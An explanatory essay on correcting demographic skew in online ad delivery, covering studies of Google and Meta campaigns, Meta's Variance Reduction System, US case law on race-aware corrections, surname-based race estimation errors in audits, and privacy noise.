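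The remaining skew in the first campaign was due to price. In the single-gender campaigns, 49.9 per cent of the spending went on ads to men, but impressions cost roughly 10 per cent more for women. If those prices held, the agency could have equalised impressions by moving a little over 2 per cent of the budget from men to women. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets repeatedly as prices change.

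They describe including unknown users as a useful compromise between fairness and cost, but the evidence that it reduced the skew is weak. The fall from 55.0 to 54.7 per cent is well within the margin of error, and in the other campaign the original figure was already close to half. The original campaigns also ran from April to November, so seasonal differences could have affected the comparison.

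Finer targeting cost more. The price of 1,000 impressions was lowest when the agency targeted everyone, higher when it targeted one gender plus unknown users, and highest when it targeted one gender alone. A public agency that targets by gender would therefore reach fewer residents on the same budget, or need more taxpayer money to reach as many.

### Leaving out unknown users

In both campaigns, single-gender targeting excluded everyone whose gender Google could not infer. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that these people are more likely to be non-binary or poor, since people with little money tend to leave less data online. A campaign about government grants could therefore miss some of the people who most need them.

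The usual measures would not detect the exclusion of users whose gender is unknown. Suppose an ad gets 400 impressions among men, 400 among women and 200 among users of unknown gender. If the advertiser switches to single-gender targeting and gets 500 among each sex, men's share of impressions among users of known gender is 50 per cent both times. The second campaign therefore looks just as fair, even though it reaches nobody of unknown gender. VRS has a similar limitation, because its calculation of variance by sex omits impressions shown to these users.

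Unknown users also make the skew uncertain. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several gender mixes for these users. If half were men, or if the mix matched that of the labelled users, the estimates barely changed. If 58 per cent were men, as one marketing company estimated for Google's users overall, the skew towards men was larger.

An agency advertising public services should therefore include unknown users by default, even though this gives it less control over the balance between men and women. It should also report how many unknown users it reached, since readers cannot tell from a single figure for skew whether those users were left out.

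### Is splitting cheap?

The two studies seem to disagree about cost because they compared splitting with different things. Imana and colleagues found that it cost less than VRS, which had itself raised the cost per person by about 12 per cent. Corpus and Koenecke found that it cost more than an ordinary campaign that made no correction.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an uncorrected campaign costs $10 for every 1,000 people it reaches, and VRS raises this to $11.20. A split campaign that costs $10.60 would be cheaper than VRS but still more expensive than the uncorrected campaign.

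Other differences make it hard to say how large the extra cost would usually be. The Facebook study measured the cost of each person reached, and the Google study measured the cost of impressions. The Facebook audiences came from voter lists that recorded everyone's race and sex, while the Google campaign relied on Google's guesses. Corpus and Koenecke also lacked the funds to run an ordinary split campaign separately, so they approximated one with their single-gender campaigns.

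### Where advertisers cannot split

Advertisers are not allowed to split their budget by demographic group for many opportunity ads. In the United States, platforms forbid demographic targeting for housing, employment and credit ads because advertisers could use it to exclude people. This also prevents an employer from reserving half its budget for women, which requires the same targeting tool. Imana and colleagues could run their test because none of their ads was actually for housing.

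Advertisers of public services have more freedom, but splitting may not be their best option. Google gives non-profit organisations free advertising if they bid no more than $2 per click. Corpus and Koenecke point out that this neutral limit can keep ads from groups that cost more to reach, and they want Google to remove it. They also suggest that agencies consider spending offline. The state of Georgia spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads for a health insurance programme but missed its enrolment targets. Outside evaluators recommended working with libraries and religious organisations instead.

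For housing, job and credit ads, the platform could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf. Imana and colleagues note that Meta already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically, and already estimates users' race for VRS. An employer could then request a balanced audience without being able to exclude anyone. Meta would still need to know, or guess, which users were women and which were Black.

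## Must a correction use protected attributes, and is that itself discrimination?

A platform that ignores race altogether cannot detect or correct a racial skew. But if it raises the bid for a landlord's ad whenever a Black user comes online, it is treating users differently because of race, which could itself count as disparate treatment.

A platform can avoid part of this dilemma by using a protected trait without letting that trait decide what a particular person sees. Courts have not said how far this would protect the platform. Estimates of race also contain errors that can hide skewed ad delivery, and some people object to platforms making these estimates at all.

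### Measuring, training and deciding

| Use of the trait | Example | Does a person's own sex change what that person sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Counting the men and women who saw a job ad | No |
| Training | Building two models and keeping the one with the smaller skew | No, because the same rule applies to everyone |
| Deciding | Raising the bid because the next user is a woman | Yes |

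Measuring skew does not by itself change which ads anyone sees, but a platform can use the results to decide how to train its model. For example, it might switch from predicting clicks to predicting applications because the skew is smaller.

Using a protected trait in the decision itself can make the decision more accurate. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, imagine a technology company that predicts applicants' job performance partly from how many optional computer-science courses they took. The number predicts performance well for most applicants but hardly at all for minority applicants, many of whom avoided the courses because they felt alienated. A model that excludes race would therefore reject many capable minority applicants. A model that uses race can give the courses less weight for those applicants, which makes it more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer. But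 two applicants who took the same courses may then get different scores because of their race.

### What VRS knows about a user

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures ad delivery by group but adjusts each bid using a numerical summary of the user, without a record of that person's race or sex. According to Timmaraju and colleagues, Meta trained the model that produces this summary to predict clicks, without using protected traits or inputs derived from them. The only group information the bidding module receives is the direction of each gap, for example that women are underserved.

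The module used batches of users to learn whose bids to raise. If women were underserved, each showing to a woman added a point to the batch's score and each showing to a man subtracted one. Suppose a batch of ten showings went to six women and four men. The module received ten summaries and a score of 2 plus some random noise, but not the sex of any individual. After many batches, it could work out which kinds of summary tended to raise the score.

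For any one user, when women are underserved:

Expected score from raising the bid = P(woman | summary) − P(man | summary)

This is positive only if the user is more likely than not to be a woman. A well-trained module therefore behaves as if it were predicting each user's sex, without being given anyone's sex. For race, it similarly raises bids for users who probably belong to an underserved group.

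The results suggest that these guesses are fairly good. In a two-week test on Meta's own platforms, VRS reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 per cent by 76 per cent for sex and 54 per cent for estimated race. Such reductions would be very unlikely if the summaries carried no information about sex or race. In their work on inferred demographics, Imana and colleagues argue that the summaries draw on such rich data that VRS probably responds to something close to users' true race.

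VRS has nearly the same effect for most users as using race and sex directly. A platform that uses behavioural data to find Black users is acting on race, just as a landlord is when he picks ZIP codes to avoid Black tenants. The purpose of VRS is much better than the landlord's, and it is a better defence than the fact that VRS doesn't use a race label.

The two approaches still differ for people whose behaviour is unusual for their group. If the module guessed sex as accurately as the vote of a hundred weak signals in the earlier example, it would misclassify 2 per cent of women as men. When women were underserved, VRS would not raise the bids for these women and might lower them. They may include the women whose interests most resemble those of the men already seeing the ad.

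### The case against correcting by race

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is an important precedent for treating a correction as discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion, and the results would have left no Black candidate eligible for the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw the results out. A group of mostly white firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that the city had acted because of race, which an employer may do to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

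A platform that raised bids for women to correct a job ad's delivery would struggle to meet this standard, because it is unclear whether the federal employment statute covers platforms. It also faces less risk of a federal lawsuit now that agencies are abandoning disparate impact.

A correction is not necessarily lawful just because it can favour any group. Ho and Xiang cite a 2007 case about popular state schools in Seattle. If a school's racial mix differed from the district's by more than 10 percentage points, the city used race as a tiebreaker to bring it closer, regardless of which group benefited. The Supreme Court struck the system down. VRS also works in both directions, and its looser limit is also 10 per cent. In another case they discuss, the Court rejected a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 points out of 150. A fixed bid multiplier for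 underserved groups looks rather similar to that system.

In 2023 the Court went further in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, ruling that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not favour applicants because of their race. The majority reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. Ads with a fixed budget have the same problem, especially if the platform lowers bids for the group that has seen more of the ads. The Court also criticised the universities' racial categories as imprecise. The same criticism could apply to VRS, which puts everyone who is not Black, Hispanic or white into a single group called "Other".

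The school and university rulings do not directly bind a private platform, because they apply the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which restricts governments, and a statute on federally funded programmes. *Ricci* interprets the employment statute, which covers private employers. Ho and Xiang note that courts often reason similarly under other civil-rights laws, so a platform could not safely ignore any of these cases.

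They could also make platforms more secretive. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that the Court had rejected racial quotas and points but allowed universities to weigh race as one of many factors. Developers who copied that approach would either avoid using race or be vague about how they used it. The 2023 decision removed most of the universities' leeway, but a company may still feel safer with a correction that outsiders cannot inspect.

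### Changing a process or preferring a person

Pauline Kim, an American law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many corrections give nobody preferential treatment, because nobody is entitled to the predictions of a biased model and replacing it takes nothing from the people it favoured. She distinguishes this from *Ricci*, in which the firefighters had already studied for and taken the test. A platform that changes its model before the next campaign upsets no comparable expectations. The Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race.

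Deborah Hellman, also a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law permits some uses of race in algorithms. A developer may be able to use race to learn which other facts are informative for each group. In the computer-science example, the company would use race to interpret applicants' courses correctly, not to give anyone a bonus.

A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The county gave police applicants a 25-part exam, then counted only nine parts, which together narrowed the racial gap while still testing fitness for the job. The county considered race in choosing those parts but marked everyone the same way, and the court found no unlawful discrimination.

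This reasoning is persuasive for measurement and for choosing between models. A platform that replaces predicted clicks with predicted applications is doing much the same thing as Nassau County did. The reasoning is less persuasive for VRS, which adjusts bids one user at a time according to which groups have already seen the ad.

Ho and Xiang suggest a defence that fits VRS better. In cases about government contracts, the Supreme Court has allowed explicit racial remedies when a public body had strong evidence of its own past discrimination and fitted the remedy to that evidence. Paired-ad audits could provide evidence of the platform's own part in a skew, but the remedy would then have to match that part. VRS aims to match the eligible audience, even if other advertisers' higher bids for one group cause some of the gap. Meta also denied wrongdoing, and no court found that it had discriminated.

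### What no court has decided

No American court appears to have decided whether a platform commits disparate treatment by correcting an ad's delivery. Meta's settlement with the Justice Department set targets by estimated race, but the judge overseeing it did not rule on whether those targets were lawful, because the two sides had agreed on the terms. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court told judges to prefer race-neutral remedies in housing cases and warned that racial targets might raise constitutional questions.

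The law is also unsettled on whether a bidding module can be discriminatory if it never receives anyone's race. The answer may depend on whether a court looks only for an explicit racial classification, which the module's inputs don't contain, or also considers that Meta built the module to change the racial mix of an ad's audience.

A white user who sued over the correction would have as much trouble showing an injury as a Black user who sued over the original skew. An advertiser with higher costs might have a more concrete injury.

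Until courts settle the question, platforms would be safest using protected traits to measure skew and to choose between models that apply one rule to everyone. They could then make adjustments for individual users only to correct whatever skew remains.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Meta records users' self-reported sex, but VRS has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. BISG starts with census figures on the racial mix of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the user lives. It assumes that, within each race, surname and location are unrelated. Bayes' rule then gives:

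P(race | surname, ZIP code) = P(race | surname) × P(ZIP code | race) ÷ sum of these products over all races

Suppose that 50 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black, 45 per cent are white and 5 per cent belong to other groups. These invented figures show the calculation for a ZIP code in which Black Americans are four times as likely to live as white Americans:

| | Share of people with the surname | Number living in the ZIP code per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimated probability |
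|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 78% |
| White | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |

VRS assigns each person their most likely race, with a threshold of 50 per cent. It would therefore count everyone with this surname in this ZIP code as Black, although 18 per cent of them are white. If the ZIP code's figures for Black and white residents were reversed, the estimate would be 75 per cent white and 21 per cent Black, and VRS would count everyone with the surname as white. So when a surname is a weak indicator of race, the method tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black ones.

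### How wrong labels can hide a skew

Imana and colleagues tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on record, using the same 50 per cent threshold. About 47 per cent of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14 per cent of those it labelled white were Black.

They then worked out what these errors would do to an audit. Suppose an auditor runs two ads to 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled white. The platform delivers the first ad without regard to race. It shows the second to Black users 13 per cent less often than the first, and to everyone else 13 per cent more often. The table compares the result with that of an auditor who knew everyone's race and could build a list that was truly half Black:

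| | Black share of first ad's audience | Black share of second ad's audience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 50% | 43.5% | 6.5 points |
| Estimated race | 50% | 47.8% | 2.2 points |

The gap shrinks because half of the people labelled Black are not Black, and the platform showed the mislabelled people the second ad more often. The gap is clearly significant with the true labels, but with the estimated labels the auditor could not rule out chance and might wrongly clear the platform.

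Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, such errors always shrink a real skew and never create a false one. An auditor who knows the error rates can largely correct for them. In the example, their correction recovers a gap of about 6 points, which is again significant. But they tested it only on simulated ads, and an auditor would need error rates for the same kind of audience. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent also helps, because it cuts the share of white people among those labelled Black to 38 per cent, but the auditor then has to leave out people whose names and addresses are ambiguous.

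The proof assumes that the platform delivers ads according to users' true race. If it delivers them by neighbourhood instead, estimated race can exaggerate a gap. Suppose 600 Black people and 200 white people live in one area, and 400 Black people and 800 white people live in another. The platform shows an ad to 10 per cent of each group in the first area and 20 per cent in the second, so it reaches 14 per cent of Black people and 18 per cent of white people overall. If surnames provide no information and the auditor labels everyone in the first area Black and everyone in the second white, the audit would find rates of 10 per cent for Black people and 20 per cent for white people. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which estimated race overstated some disparities and understated others, though it could still help to show their direction.

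These errors make Meta's compliance figures for race less certain than those for sex. A housing ad within 5 per cent of its baseline by estimated race may be further from it by true race. Guidehouse, the firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, acknowledged that the 50 per cent threshold might affect the results but accepted it as best practice, according to Imana and colleagues' evaluation of VRS. The researchers caution that their findings about paired ads may not apply to VRS, which measures skew differently.

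### Privacy

Some people object to platforms estimating their race or sex at all, however accurate the estimates are. Corpus and Koenecke argue that platforms deny users control over their identities by labelling them without asking, and that labels such as "male" and "female" leave out non-binary people. European limits on sensitive data may rule out some of these estimates.

An outside advertiser, such as a public agency, would need surnames and addresses to use BISG, and might have to buy them from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Corpus and Koenecke warn that buying this data could damage public trust, and cite research in which brokers' own demographic labels were less accurate than a coin toss.

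Platforms already infer users' demographics because advertisers pay to target them. Banning this inference only for fairness audits would leave the commercial use untouched and make discrimination harder to find. A better compromise would be to keep the estimates separate from the ad system and use them only for opportunity ads, such as those for jobs or housing. Platforms can also invite users to state their race, as Meta and LinkedIn have done, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

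Meta adds random noise to its counts of who saw an ad. This is a form of differential privacy, which makes it hard to tell from a count whether it includes a particular person. VRS adds noise to each batch of impressions, so the errors build up, although some cancel out. If the noise typically changes a group's count by 2 in each batch, the total after 100 batches is typically off by 2 × √100 = 20. That is about 3 per cent for a group with 600 impressions but 40 per cent for a group with 50. VRS could therefore more easily misjudge whether a small group was underserved. Meta has published neither the size of its batches nor the amount of noise, so outsiders cannot calculate the real error.

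Imana and colleagues question what the noise protects, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can apply the public formula, and advertisers never see the counts. Their criticism is convincing for the data that Meta gave its reviewer, since a strict confidentiality agreement could have bound the reviewer instead. It is less convincing for the bidding module. If each batch contained one person and no noise, the score would reveal whether that person belonged to an underserved group, and Meta could no longer say that it had trained the module without individuals' race or sex. The researchers recommend that future settlements require certification that the company has applied the noise properly.
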